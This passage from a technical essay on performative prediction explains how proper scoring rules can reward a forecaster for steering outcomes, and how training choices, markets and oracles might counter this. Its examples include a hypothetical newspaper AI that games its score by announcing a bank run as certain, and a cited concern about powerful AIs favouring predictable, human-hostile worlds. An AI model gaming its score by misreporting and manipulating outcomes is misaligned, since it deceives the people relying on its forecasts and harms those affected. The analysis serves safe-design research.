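V′(p) = 2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p),

where f′(p) is the slope of the response function. At a fixed point the first term is zero, which leaves f′(p)(1 − 2p). This equals 0.32 at p = 0.1, −0.245 at 0.6 and −0.512 at 0.9. The AI can therefore lower its penalty by reporting slightly less than 0.1, or slightly more than 0.6 or 0.9.

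The factor 1 − 2p is the difference between the penalty for reporting p if the event happens, (1 − p)², and the penalty if it doesn't, p². After reporting 0.9, for example, the AI receives a penalty of 0.01 if there is a run and 0.81 if there isn't, so it scores better if there is a run. Moving the report slightly away from the truth adds very little to the expected penalty, because the added penalty is the square of the gap, while making a run more likely reduces the expected penalty in proportion to the increase in probability.

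*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, the 2022 post that grew into the paper, compares forecasting to betting. Suppose a trader is buying contracts that each pay $1 if a candidate wins. If she can't affect the election, she should stop when the price reaches her estimate of the candidate's chances. But if she holds 100 contracts and buying one more would raise the candidate's chances by a tenth of a percentage point, her existing contracts gain ten cents in expected value. She should then buy the extra contract even if it costs a few cents more than it is worth, so the price at which she stops no longer matches her estimate.

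An honest report strictly between 0 and 1 can be optimal only if f′(p)(1 − 2p) = 0. This happens if small changes in the report don't change the event's probability, or if the honest report is exactly 0.5, where both outcomes carry the same penalty. Even then it may not be optimal. At an honest report of 0.5, the second derivative of V is 2 − 4f′(0.5), so the honest report locally maximizes the penalty if the slope of f there is more than 0.5. A credence of 0.5 is best for Alice, whose slope is −1, and worst for Bob, whose slope is 1.

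The newspaper's AI would be hard to catch from its record. If many similar banks got the same forecast, about 95% of the predicted runs would happen, which looks like slight overconfidence. The record wouldn't show that a forecast of 0.1 would have been exactly right and would have kept most of the banks open.

### A single fixed point is no protection

The bank run has three fixed points, which give the AI several possible worlds to choose from, but a false report can score best even with only one. This happened with the share-price forecast, and it can happen when the forecast has a weaker influence. If f(p) = 0.6 + 0.25p, the only fixed point is 0.8, but the expected penalty is lowest at p = 0.95, where the true chance is 0.8375. The forecaster therefore overstates the chance by about 11 percentage points. Compared with an honest report of 0.8, the penalty for uncertainty falls from 0.16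 to 0.136. The gap between the report and the true chance adds 0.013, for a total of about 0.149, which is still lower than 0.16.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already solved this kind of case. In Chan's "drift" model, an event with initial probability c moves part of the way towards whatever the expert reports. If a is the fraction of the distance it moves, then f(p) = ap + (1 − a)c, and c is the fixed point. Without audits, and for a below 0.5, Chan's formula for the best report under the quadratic score is

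c + a(2c − 1)/(2 − 4a),

cut off at 0 or 1 if the result lies outside that range. With c = 0.8 and a = 0.25 this gives 0.95. The formula pushes reports away from 0.5, so the expert exaggerates likely events and plays down unlikely ones. If a is above 0.5, V curves downwards everywhere, and the best report is always 0 or 1.

Chan also asked whether a threat of audits would keep the expert honest. In the model, the expected fine is proportional to the square of the misreport. If it is k/2 times that square, the expert's best report in the example is 0.8 + 0.15/(k + 1). Raising k from 0 to 1 lowers the report from 0.95 to 0.875, and k = 9 lowers it to 0.815. No finite k brings it to 0.8, because the fine, like the penalty for the gap, is almost zero for a small misreport. Chan proved that the same result holds for every strictly proper rule in the model, unless the initial probability is 0,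 0.5 or 1.

A second model, "reversion", covers self-defeating forecasts. If a forecaster declares an election nearly certain, the favourite's supporters may stay at home, which makes the result closer. The distortion is then reversed, and the expert understates the favourite's chances. If the favourite starts with an 80% chance, the best report under the Brier penalty is about 68%, which makes the true chance about 76%. This direction follows from the slope formula, because f′ is negative and the sign of f′(p)(1 − 2p) therefore changes.

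Chan's standard of honesty is questionable in this second model. Chan counts any report other than the initial 80% as manipulation, but publishing 80% lowers the chance to about 69%, which makes the forecast wrong. The correct public forecast is about 73%. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this problem by judging a report against the chance after the report is made. Chan acknowledges that it is hard to say what counts as manipulation when every possible report changes the chance of the event.

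Chan proposes paying the expert a fixed fee and relying entirely on the fines. With no score to improve, the expert minimises the expected fine by reporting the initial probability. This requires an auditor who can tell how far the report was from the truth, and a client with such an auditor would have less need for the expert. A fixed fee also gives the expert no reason to work at finding the truth. Chan adds that it is unclear how anyone would impose an audit cost on an algorithm.

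### Why changing the scoring rule doesn't help much

So far the examples have used the Brier penalty. The statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery showed in 2007 that every proper scoring rule has the same underlying form, which lets Oesterheld and colleagues prove results about all of them. Treat the score as a reward, so that higher is better, and let G(p) be the expected score for reporting p when the chance really is p. G must be convex, meaning that it curves upwards, and if g(p) is its slope, the expected score for reporting p when the chance is q is

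S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p).

This is the height at q of the straight line that touches the curve at p. A convex curve lies above all such lines, so when q is fixed the forecaster does best by reporting q. But a strictly convex curve has to rise towards at least one end of the scale, so an honest forecaster has a higher expected score at some values of q than at others. The curvature that rewards honest reports therefore also rewards changing q, for a forecaster who can influence it.

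The paper derives its first general result from this. For every strictly proper rule and every probability c between 0 and 1, there is a response function whose only fixed point is c but under which some false report scores better. The proof starts from Bob's leap, where f(p) = p and every report comes true. Because G is strictly convex, some other report r scores better than c. Tilting f slightly makes c the only fixed point. The report r is then slightly false, but if the tilt is small enough, its score hardly changes and is still better than c's.

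In an extreme illustration from the paper, a report of p produces a true chance of f(p) = 0.024 + 0.97p for reports up to 0.8, and 0.8 for higher reports. The only correct forecast is 0.8, which has a Brier penalty of 0.16. The report with the lowest penalty is 0, which produces a true chance of 2.4% and a penalty of only 0.024. That report is 2.4 percentage points from the true chance it produces, but 80 points from the correct forecast.

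The second result concerns how often honesty is optimal. Suppose we draw f at random from a wide range of smooth functions, so that no particular combination of value and slope has positive probability. Then with probability 1, no fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is optimal. An honest optimum there requires f′ or g to be exactly zero, as the slope formula showed for the Brier penalty, and a random draw almost never meets this condition. The assumption excludes perfectly flat functions, such as those for comets, and the theorem doesn't give the size of the error, which might be tiny.

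For the size there is a separate bound. With two outcomes, if the best report p lies strictly between 0 and 1, then

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p).

For the Brier penalty, g(p)/g′(p) is p − 0.5. This matches the earlier example, where 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.1125. If the slope of f never exceeds L in absolute value, the error is at most L/2, because p − 0.5 is never larger than 0.5 in absolute value. With L = 0.25, the best-scoring report is at most 12.5 points from the true chance. The bound also holds when the best-scoring report is 0 or 1. If L is below 1, the best-scoring report is at most L/(2 − 2L) from the fixed point.

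The logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, has a smaller bound of about 0.22L. It also gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who was certain and wrong. In the bank-run example, this would stop the AI from reporting that a run is certain, but the report with the best expected score would still be about 0.97 and would lead to a true chance of about 0.94. The error would shrink from 5.4 percentage points to less than 4.

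Developers already train forecasting systems with these rules. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), researchers trained the language model GPT-OSS-120b on questions drawn from news events, using five proper scoring rules as alternative rewards. The model trained on the Brier score achieved the best Brier score, while the one trained on the logarithmic score was the best calibrated. All the events had already resolved, so the models' forecasts could not affect the outcomes. The results of Oesterheld and colleagues apply when a forecaster expects to be scored on events that its published forecasts can still affect.

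### Forcing reports close to the truth

Since the bound depends on g(p)/g′(p), a designer can choose a rule that makes this ratio small. If g(p) = e^(Kp) for some large constant K, the ratio is 1/K everywhere. The error is then at most L/K, so with two outcomes the designer can make the error as small as she likes.

The drawback is that the penalty for a given misreport also grows as e^(Kp). A designer who knows that L is 0.25 and wants to keep the error below one percentage point needs K = 25. The penalty for a misreport when the true chance is 75% is then about 270,000 times the penalty for an equally large misreport when the true chance is 25%. If L could be as high as 1, the ratio would be about 5 × 10²¹. A human expert would have to risk a fortune on some questions and a tiny fraction of a cent on others. An AI trained this way might learn to forecast well only where the penalties are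 large.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule that keeps the error below ε for every response function with slopes up to L must have stakes that vary exponentially in 1/ε, even among moderate probabilities such as those between one quarter and three quarters.

With three outcomes, for any limit L on the forecaster's influence, there is some level of error that no proper scoring rule can rule out, even with extreme stakes. The possible reports form a line when there are two outcomes, but they fill a triangle when there are three. Contour lines of G across this triangle connect reports that earn the same honest score. A forecaster can move its report along a contour while losing little of its score. If the audience reacts in a way that shifts the outcome probabilities toward a point where honest scores are higher, the forecaster gains by moving. The proof constructs a response function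 of this kind for every rule.

This is a worst-case result, and the error the proof forces is only about 0.013 × L when L is small. So the theorem shows that no rule is perfect, but it doesn't show that every rule will do badly in practice. Still, most important questions have more than two answers, and Boeken and colleagues found that ordinary proper rules can also fail for conditional forecasts.

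### Preferring one correct forecast to another

Even if a designer excluded all false reports, so that the newspaper's AI could publish only 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, the score would still affect which one it published. The expected Brier penalty of an honest report is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for 0.6 but only 0.09 for 0.1 or 0.9. An honest expert trying to minimize this penalty would avoid 0.6 and be indifferent between the bank probably surviving and probably failing.

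Under any strictly proper rule, a fixed point between two others is never the best, because either all the fixed points above it or all those below it score better. If the rule treats the two outcomes symmetrically, the forecaster scores highest at the fixed point furthest from 0.5, which makes the world most predictable. The 2022 post argues that this is a serious danger with a powerful AI, because the most predictable worlds are more likely to be ones where humans are dead or under the control of a misaligned AI.

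Asymmetric rules can favour a particular outcome. The post gives a strictly proper rule under which an honest report of p has an expected score of p², which rises as the event becomes more likely. This rule is equivalent to the Brier score plus a bonus of 1 if the event happens. The rule remains strictly proper because the bonus depends only on the outcome, so it doesn't change the best report for a forecaster who can't affect that outcome. But it rewards a forecaster who can affect the outcome for making the event happen. Strict propriety therefore doesn't determine which outcome a rule rewards the forecaster for bringing about.

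The exponential rule is asymmetric too. With K = 100, the AI's best report is about 0.915, which leads to a true chance of a bank run of 0.909. Under the mirror-image rule, which swaps the roles of the two outcomes, the best report is about 0.094 and the true chance is 0.098. Both reports are within one percentage point of the true chance, but the first rule leads to a 91% chance of a bank run and the second to a 10% chance.

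A designer could try to use this by adding an extra penalty to the Brier penalty whenever there is a run. An extra penalty of only 0.03 moves the best report from 1 to about 0.03, and the chance of a run from 95% to 8%. That is much better for the bank, but the designer has to know which outcome is better, and she is now openly rewarding the AI for influencing events. The AI also still misreports the risk, announcing 3% when it is 8%. For more complicated questions, where nobody can list the possible outcomes and rank them in advance, it is hard to see how she would choose the extra penalties.

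Oesterheld and colleagues therefore favour methods that hold the outcome's probability fixed while adjusting the forecast. These methods lead to stable forecasts, and the starting conditions, not the score, determine which fixed point the forecaster reaches.

### How large the errors might be

To estimate how wrong the best-scoring reports tend to be, the paper simulates random audiences. For events with five possible outcomes, a randomly chosen linear function turns the forecast's five probabilities into the true ones. To build this function, the simulation randomly draws, for each outcome, the list of true probabilities that would follow if the forecaster declared that outcome certain. A less confident forecast produces an average of those five lists, weighted by the forecast's own probabilities.

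The experiment generated 1,000 such functions and searched for the report with the best quadratic score in each case. It stopped 52 runs that took longer than two minutes, which left 948. It then measured the distance from the best-scoring report to the true probabilities that follow it, called the inaccuracy, and the distance from that report to the fixed point. Both are Euclidean distances, calculated by squaring the difference in probability for each of the five outcomes, adding the squares and taking the square root.

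| Distance from the best-scoring report | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the true probabilities that follow it | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| To the fixed point | 0.152 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

A forecaster who moves about seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another and gets the other three right has an inaccuracy of 0.100. The largest possible distance is about 1.41, between two lists that each give certainty to a different outcome. The typical error is therefore noticeable, but the reports aren't useless. Half of the runs had an inaccuracy below 0.076.

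Inaccuracy correlated more strongly with the fixed point's distance from an even spread over the five outcomes (0.41) than with the strength of the forecaster's influence (0.31). This fits the two-outcome formula, where the forecaster has no stake in the outcome at a probability of 0.5 and a growing stake further away. It suggests that a client should worry most about forecasts of events that are already likely or unlikely, even if the audience gives the forecast only modest attention.

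These averages describe the randomly generated functions, and nobody knows whether real audiences respond in similar ways. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, surveyed the field and knew of no work that had recorded a full response function from real deployments. Recording one would require publishing many different forecasts and observing what followed each, which could be very expensive or even unethical. A newspaper can't announce that a bank run is certain just to find out what depositors would do. Researchers have therefore relied on invented functions, or on real data with an invented response added.

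The simulations also use only linear functions, whereas panics and elections may have thresholds. The fixed function f omits time and reputation. Depositors who have seen several exaggerated forecasts may start to discount them, so the same report would have a different effect. The problem would remain, because the theorems apply to the new response function too, though the distortion could change in size and even direction. But an AI that makes millions of forecasts could have far more total influence than any single forecast suggests.

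The most important simplification may be that the expert knows f. A forecaster who doesn't know how depositors will react can't work out that announcing that a run is certain scores best. The general theorems show what a well-informed forecaster gains from misreporting, and they don't depend on whether the examples are realistic. Whether an actual system would discover this gain depends on how it learns, particularly on whether its training compares the scores of different published forecasts or only corrects each forecast against the outcome that followed.

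## Retraining a forecaster on the outcomes it caused

The newspaper's AI could learn from experience in two ways. It could try different forecasts, record their scores, and keep the ones that scored well. After forecasts for many similar banks, it would discover that announcing that a run is certain earns the lowest penalty. Or it could publish a forecast, wait for the outcomes, and correct the forecast to fit them. Companies usually use the second method, retraining their prediction models on recent data. If this process settles, it does so at a fixed point.

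Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) built a theory of learning around this process in an earlier paper, also called *Performative Prediction*. In their opening example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant may default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then retrains its model on the new loans, and the new model changes the next loans. Practitioners tend to see this as chasing data that keeps shifting. Perdomo and colleagues ask when the process reaches an equilibrium.

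### When refitting settles

Let θ stand for a model's adjustable numbers, D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model, and ℓ(z; θ) for its loss on a data point z. If θₜ is the model in use, retraining replaces it with

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ).

Every candidate θ faces the data that the current model produced, so no candidate gains or loses from the data it would have produced itself. This is how refitting holds outcomes fixed. For a single yes-or-no event and the Brier penalty, the formula becomes

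pₜ₊₁ = the p that minimises B(p, f(pₜ)) = f(pₜ).

The forecaster reports the frequency that followed its last forecast. With the share-price function f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p and a first forecast of 0, the later forecasts are 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and so on, approaching 0.4. The distance to 0.4 halves each round and is less than one percentage point after six rounds.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges under three conditions:

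- **Sensitivity.** If two models differ by a distance d, their data distributions differ by at most εd. The paper measures the second distance by how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.
- **Joint smoothness.** The gradient of the loss changes by at most β times any change in the model or in the data point.
- **Strong convexity.** As a function of θ, the loss curves upwards at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative γ.

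One round of refitting then multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε < γ/β, this factor is below 1, so refitting converges to a single stable model from any starting point. For the Brier penalty, β and γ are both 2 and ε is the largest slope of f, so the condition requires the slope to stay below 1. This also guarantees that f has a unique fixed point.

The paper gives a counterexample for dropping each condition. The most surprising one concerns strong convexity. Suppose the loss is y × θ, where θ can be anything from −1 to 1, and the outcome y is a small fraction of the current θ. Retraining sets θ to −1 after a positive outcome and to 1 after a negative one, so the model alternates between the two forever, however weak its influence on the outcome. In ordinary machine learning, strong convexity mostly makes training faster, but here retraining may never settle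 without it.

Alice's case shows what happens when a prediction influences its outcome too strongly. Her chance of promotion is 1 minus her credence, so refitting takes her from 0.9 to 0.1 and back again, and she never reaches 0.5. In practice, finite data also introduces sampling error, so Perdomo and colleagues guarantee only that the model ends up near the stable one. Their proof requires ε to be below half the usual limit, and the amount of data it needs per round grows exponentially with the number of measured features. Kehrenberg and colleagues add that even perfect refitting reaches the stable point only in the limit, so practitioners stop once the updates become small.

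Because stable models and optimal ones are different things, it matters how far apart they can be. If s is stable and o is optimal, Perdomo and colleagues show that

distance from o to s ≤ 2Kε/γ,

where K limits how quickly the loss changes with the data. For the Brier penalty the proof takes a few lines. Let d be the distance between the two forecasts and L the largest slope of f. On the outcomes that s produces, reporting o would add exactly d² to the penalty. Reporting o also shifts the event's probability by at most Ld, which lowers the penalty by at most Ld. Since o has the best score overall, the reduction must be at least as large as the addition, so d ≤ L. In the share-price case, L is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.4. A stable forecast is therefore close to the best-scoring one when the audience pays little attention, but the bound is useless for the bank run, where the slope reaches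 about 1.24 and no two forecasts can differ by more than 1.

### The bank run from two starting points

The bank-run function doesn't satisfy the convergence condition. Refitting still converges, but the forecast it converges to depends on the starting forecast. The table shows the forecasts the newspaper would publish if it started at 0.5 or 0.7 and then always reported the frequency of runs that followed its last forecast.

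| Round | First forecast 0.5 | First forecast 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.718 |
| 2 | 0.446 | 0.738 |
| 5 | 0.317 | 0.803 |
| 10 | 0.116 | 0.880 |
| Limit | 0.1 | 0.9 |

First forecasts below 0.6 lead to 0.1, and those above 0.6 lead to 0.9. A fixed point attracts nearby forecasts if the slope of f there is between −1 and 1. The slope is 0.4 at 0.1 and 0.64 at 0.9, but 1.225 at 0.6, so a small departure from 0.6 grows by about a fifth with each round. A newspaper that started at exactly 0.6 would soon leave it, because the observed frequency of runs would not stay at exactly 60%.

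Nobody in this process is trying to cause a bank run. The first forecast might come from old records or a developer's rough guess, and starting at 0.61 instead of 0.59 eventually raises the chance of a run from 10% to 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues consider it a safety advantage that such details determine the fixed point, since the AI isn't choosing among possible worlds for its own purposes. This is an advantage over an AI that predicts a run with certainty whatever the starting point, but depositors still end up with a 90% chance of a run if the first guess was 0.7.

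### Two gradients

Modern AI systems learn by many small adjustments, not by complete refits, so the same choice comes up inside each training step. The step follows the gradient, the rate at which the penalty changes as the forecast changes. For the expected Brier penalty there are two candidates:

outcomes held fixed: 2(p − f(p))

outcomes free to respond: 2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

The extra term in the second line is the reward for moving the event's probability, and it pulled the best-scoring report away from the truth. A stop-gradient, a programming instruction included in common machine-learning libraries, removes this term. The program still uses the value of f(p) but treats it as a constant when calculating the gradient, so the gradient ignores the forecast's effect on the score through the audience. Treutlein and Hudson, in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, point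 out that no ordinary mathematical function behaves like a stop-gradient, since a function that always returns its input can't have a slope of zero.

Small steps along the two gradients take the newspaper's AI to different forecasts:

| First forecast | Outcomes held fixed | Chance of a run | Outcomes free to respond | Chance of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.03 | 8% |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 10% | 1 | 95% |
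| 0.7 | 0.9 | 90% | 1 | 95% |

The starting point matters in both columns, because small steps lead only to the nearest low point. Training with outcomes held fixed always ends with a correct forecast, while training with the full gradient never does. When the forecast starts at 0.55, the choice of gradient also determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

A developer can get the first gradient without knowing f or adding any special instruction. Training treats the recorded outcome as a constant, so the gradient leaves out the forecast's effect on that outcome. Suppose the AI publishes a forecast of 0.9 and is then trained on what happens. The gradient is 2(0.9 − 1) = −0.2 if there is a run and 2(0.9 − 0) = 1.8 if there isn't. Since a run follows 90% of the time, the average gradient is zero and the forecast stays at 0.9.

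Other common methods give the second gradient. In reinforcement learning with policy gradients, the system samples forecasts and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. It could also learn to estimate the score of each possible forecast and publish the one it rates highest. Treutlein and Hudson explain that both methods lead to performatively optimal reports, because each forecast's score reflects the outcomes it brought about. So with the same scoring rule and the same questions, one developer could get honest forecasts while another, using a different training method, gets a forecaster that causes bank runs by predicting them.

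The choice of scoring rule matters much less once outcomes are held fixed. Treutlein and Hudson derive the gradient of the reward as g′(p)(f(p) − p) for any proper rule whose expected honest score G(p) has slope g(p). If g′ is positive, this gradient is zero only at fixed points. Adding a bonus of 1 whenever there is a run gave a score-maximising forecaster a reason to cause one, but it doesn't change the gradient here, because the bonus doesn't depend on p once the outcome is fixed. For the same reason, a designer can't use a penalty for runs to guide the AI towards 0.1.

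Small steps also converge in some cases where complete refits don't, because they only require f′ to be below 1 at the fixed point, whereas complete refits also require it to be above −1. In the example of the government whose threshold for social distancing lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the chance of an outbreak falls from 1 to 0 across that range. Complete refitting from 0.45 gives 0.75, then 0, then 1, then 0 again. If the forecaster moves only a tenth of the way to the observed frequency each time, it goes from 0.45 to 0.48 and then 0.492, approaching 0.5.

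A stop-gradient prevents training from rewarding a forecast's effect on the outcome only within the training step. Treutlein and Hudson warn that an outer search can still reward that effect. Suppose the newspaper trains its AI with outcomes held fixed, but also tunes a setting that pushes finished forecasts towards 0 or 1, and keeps whichever value gives the lowest penalty over a year of published forecasts. If training has settled at 0.9, the search will select a value that pushes the forecast to 1, since that lowers the penalty. The trained system may also have learned an aim that fitted the training examples but leads to different behaviour on new questions.

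### Regret and markets

Theorists often judge a forecaster who learns over time by her regret, the difference between her total score and that of the best rival. When forecasts are performative, meaning that they affect the outcomes, the theorist must choose which outcomes to score the rival on. Treutlein and Hudson use the outcomes that followed the forecaster's own reports, and they let the rival know f(p), the probability of the event once forecast p is published. Under the Brier penalty, the expected regret from one forecast is then (p − f(p))², the squared difference between the forecast and the probability it produces.

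They prove, for continuous response functions and any strictly proper rule whose scores don't vary too wildly, that average regret goes to zero exactly when the average gap between p and f(p) does. The forecasts needn't converge. A newspaper that kept switching between 0.1 and 0.9 would have no average regret in the long run. One that always forecast a run with certainty would accumulate regret of about 0.003 per forecast, because a rival forecast of 0.946 would have scored better on the same outcomes.

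In 2022, Jagadeesan and colleagues used a different comparison, in which the rival faces the outcomes its own forecasts would have caused. By that definition, the honest newspaper at 0.9 has regret of 0.036 per forecast, because announcing that a run was certain would have scored better. "No regret" can therefore describe either an honest forecaster or a successful manipulator, so a developer who reads that an algorithm has no regret needs to check which definition applies.

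Prediction markets offer another way to weaken the incentive to steer, by dividing the influence among many people. In Treutlein and Hudson's model, every trader submits one forecast, the market publishes an average weighted by the traders' capital, and a proper scoring rule pays each trader. If a trader's share of the capital is w, her forecast differs from the true chance by at most w times the usual distortion. Under the Brier penalty, with P as the market's forecast and pᵢ as hers,

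|f(P) − pᵢ| ≤ w × |f′(P)| × |pᵢ − 0.5|.

With 100 equal traders, the bank-run market has an equilibrium at a forecast of about 90.7%, which leads to a 90.4% chance of a run. A single forecaster would announce 100% and be wrong by over five points. The traders are nearly honest because none of them gains much by moving the market, but the bank still probably fails. Another equilibrium is close to 10%, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the traders will reach.

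The model simplifies real markets by assuming that all traders know f, forecast once, and have no private information. A few large traders can also make the published average wrong even when each small trader is accurate. Readers might then do better to follow the small traders, but if everyone did so, the outcome would no longer depend on the market average. The protection also depends on traders being independent. A hundred copies of one AI, trained together to maximise their joint score, would have the same incentives as a single large trader.

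### The garden of imps as a response function

Emily's garden fits the same formulas. Let x be her credence in the child she sees, and y her credence in each of the ten in the summerhouse. The true chances that follow are

f(x, y) = (1, 1 − x/2).

Suppose she has taken the bribe, so her credences are (0, 1). Refitting moves them to (1, 1), because all eleven children are outside. Now that she is certain of the child she sees, the other ten come out only half the time, so the next refit gives (1, 0.5), and further refits change nothing. Any other starting point also leads to (1, 0.5) within two rounds. The performative optimum is (0, 1), the credences she held when she took the bribe.

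Refitting converges here even though Emily's influence on ten children at once is too strong for the convergence theorem to apply. It converges because her influence works only through x, which reaches its final value in the first round.

Konek and Levinstein's rule S compares Emily's credences with every alternative, using the chances that her present credences have produced. This matches the retraining formula exactly, which compares models using the data that the present model has produced. Refitting repeatedly is equivalent to moving each time to the credences that S ranks first. While Emily is in the bribed state, S ranks certainty about all eleven children best, so that certainty is an inaccurate intermediate step towards the honest credences.

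Oesterheld and colleagues describe stable forecasts through a two-player game. One player chooses a forecast p to score well against a probability q, and the other chooses q to match f(p). If they move at the same time, their choices are a Nash equilibrium exactly when p is a fixed point of f and q equals p. If the forecaster moves first, she picks the performatively optimal forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues connect the simultaneous game with a "deliberational" form of causal decision theory that Greaves also discussed. In that theory, an option must still look best once one has decided on it.

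The analogy has limits. To refit, Emily would have to visit the garden repeatedly and count the children, but she wouldn't need to know that they can read her mind. S instead evaluates her credences at a single moment by what her evidence implies about the chances.

The two also differ from some accounts of evidence in how they treat starting points. In Bob's leap, every credence is a fixed point, so refitting leaves his credence where it started. Konek and Levinstein also accept any credence in this case, but on the version of N that Carr discusses, Bob's earlier evidence determines which credence he should have. A neural network's first forecast may come from random numbers, which aren't evidence.

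The shared formula needs a separate justification. Konek and Levinstein hold outcomes fixed because they think beliefs should match the world. A developer may do so only because recorded outcomes are convenient to train on, and could switch to comparing scores if that earned more. Refitting a forecaster doesn't lead it to take Emily's bribe, but this doesn't show that Emily was irrational to take it.

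### When no single forecast is stable

If the government's threshold is a known 0.5, there is no fixed point. Refitting produces the forecasts 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, each completely wrong. Perdomo and colleagues used an almost identical example in 2020 to show why the sensitivity of outcomes to predictions needs a limit. Such abrupt changes in outcomes are common in practice, because people often act when a prediction crosses a threshold.

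When influence is strong but continuous, the difficulty is instead in finding a stable model. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), stable models exist however large the sensitivity is, as long as it is finite. But Anagnostides and colleagues proved in 2026 that finding one beyond the range of the original theorem is PPAD-hard. No efficient method is known for PPAD-hard problems, which include finding equilibria in general games.

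Two recent lines of work avoid this problem. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) replaces the single stable model with a stable mixture, a set of models from which the forecaster draws at random. A mixture is stable if no single model would do noticeably better, on average, on the data the mixture generates. The paper shows that many ordinary learning algorithms, including gradient descent on incoming data, reach such mixtures even where no stable model exists. In the distancing example, small corrections would keep the forecast near 0.5, outbreaks would occur about half the time, and no fixed forecast would fit that record better.

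Reaching a stable mixture this way can require deploying very many different models. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* starts from a direct proof that stable mixtures exist and uses it to find them with few deployments. This matters when each deployment takes a year of lending or a season of public health policy.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) keeps the single model but assumes instead that some part of what it predicts, even a small part, doesn't depend on the model. Refitting can then converge despite strong feedback, as long as each update includes a suitable rescaling or a penalty on large values. If the feedback is linear in the predictions, two consecutive updates are enough to measure its strength and calculate the stable point. For example, the share-price function produces successive forecasts of 0, 0.2 and 0.3. Each change is half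 the one before, so the sequence converges to 0.2/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4, and the forecaster can move there at once.

Oesterheld and colleagues point out that adding the extra penalty to a proper scoring rule for probability forecasts makes the rule improper. A forecaster would then no longer do best by reporting its true probabilities, even for events its forecasts can't affect, such as the paths of comets. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* avoids this problem by measuring the feedback and then removing the penalty's effect, which works only if the feedback is linear.

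### Stable forecasts that do harm

Even when refitting works perfectly, it doesn't protect against forecasts that come true because people acted on them badly. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer end-stage cancer patients because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only patients with a good prognosis, who are the ones with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients it would have helped.

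Suppose, for example, that half the hospital's patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. Treatment raises six-month survival from 30% to 50% in the fast-growing group, but survival in the slow-growing group is 70% with or without it. The hospital used to treat everyone and now treats only patients with a predicted survival above 60%.

Hospitals commonly judge such a model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. On these numbers, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 after the hospital starts using the model. It rises because survival in the fast-growing group has fallen by 20 percentage points, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart.

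Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this isn't an isolated case. They consider a single yes-or-no feature, a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one, and a new policy of treating only the group predicted to do better. If the treatment helps both groups at least a little, the AUC can't fall. But the new policy harms patients if the hospital used to treat everyone, because one group loses a useful treatment, and it helps them if the hospital used to treat no one, because one group gains that treatment. The AUC can rise by the same amount in both cases. In their simulations, the AUC of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1, even when treatment effects weren't unusually strong.

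The reverse also happens. If doctors give preventive drugs to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, and the drugs work, those patients have fewer heart attacks and the model looks worse. A hospital that judged the model only by its AUC might then withdraw it even though it was saving lives.

A calibration check reveals the damage at first, because the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% now survive. But retraining removes this warning. The new model predicts 30%, the hospital continues to withhold treatment, and 30% survive. The forecast is now performatively stable, and the recent records include no treated patients with fast-growing tumours, so they don't show that half used to survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a related result for a single deployment. In their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after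 the hospital starts using it has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment makes no difference.

These theorems cover a very simple hospital, and the paper leaves continuous measurements and more varied treatment histories to later work. But the mechanism doesn't seem to depend on these simplifications. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar risk with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. If a model is used to deny ECMO to groups whose predicted survival is below 10%, such as some stem-cell transplant patients, their survival may get worse. Later improvements in the machine could make them good candidates, but doctors would have no cases to learn this from.

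Since accuracy can't distinguish these situations, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend measuring how using the model affects patients. The best test is to give the model to randomly selected clinicians and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests a partial remedy during training, giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. Large medical databases may still include patients whose doctors saw no AI prediction, or who were treated even though the AI predicted a poor outcome. Relying on these patients means learning from fewer cases, but their outcomes can still contradict the model's predictions.

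## An oracle scored only when nobody reads its answer

Developers can deliberately create cases that no prediction has influenced, instead of searching old records for them. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed an oracle that is scored only on answers that nobody reads. They called it a counterfactual oracle because its best answer describes what would happen if nobody read that answer.

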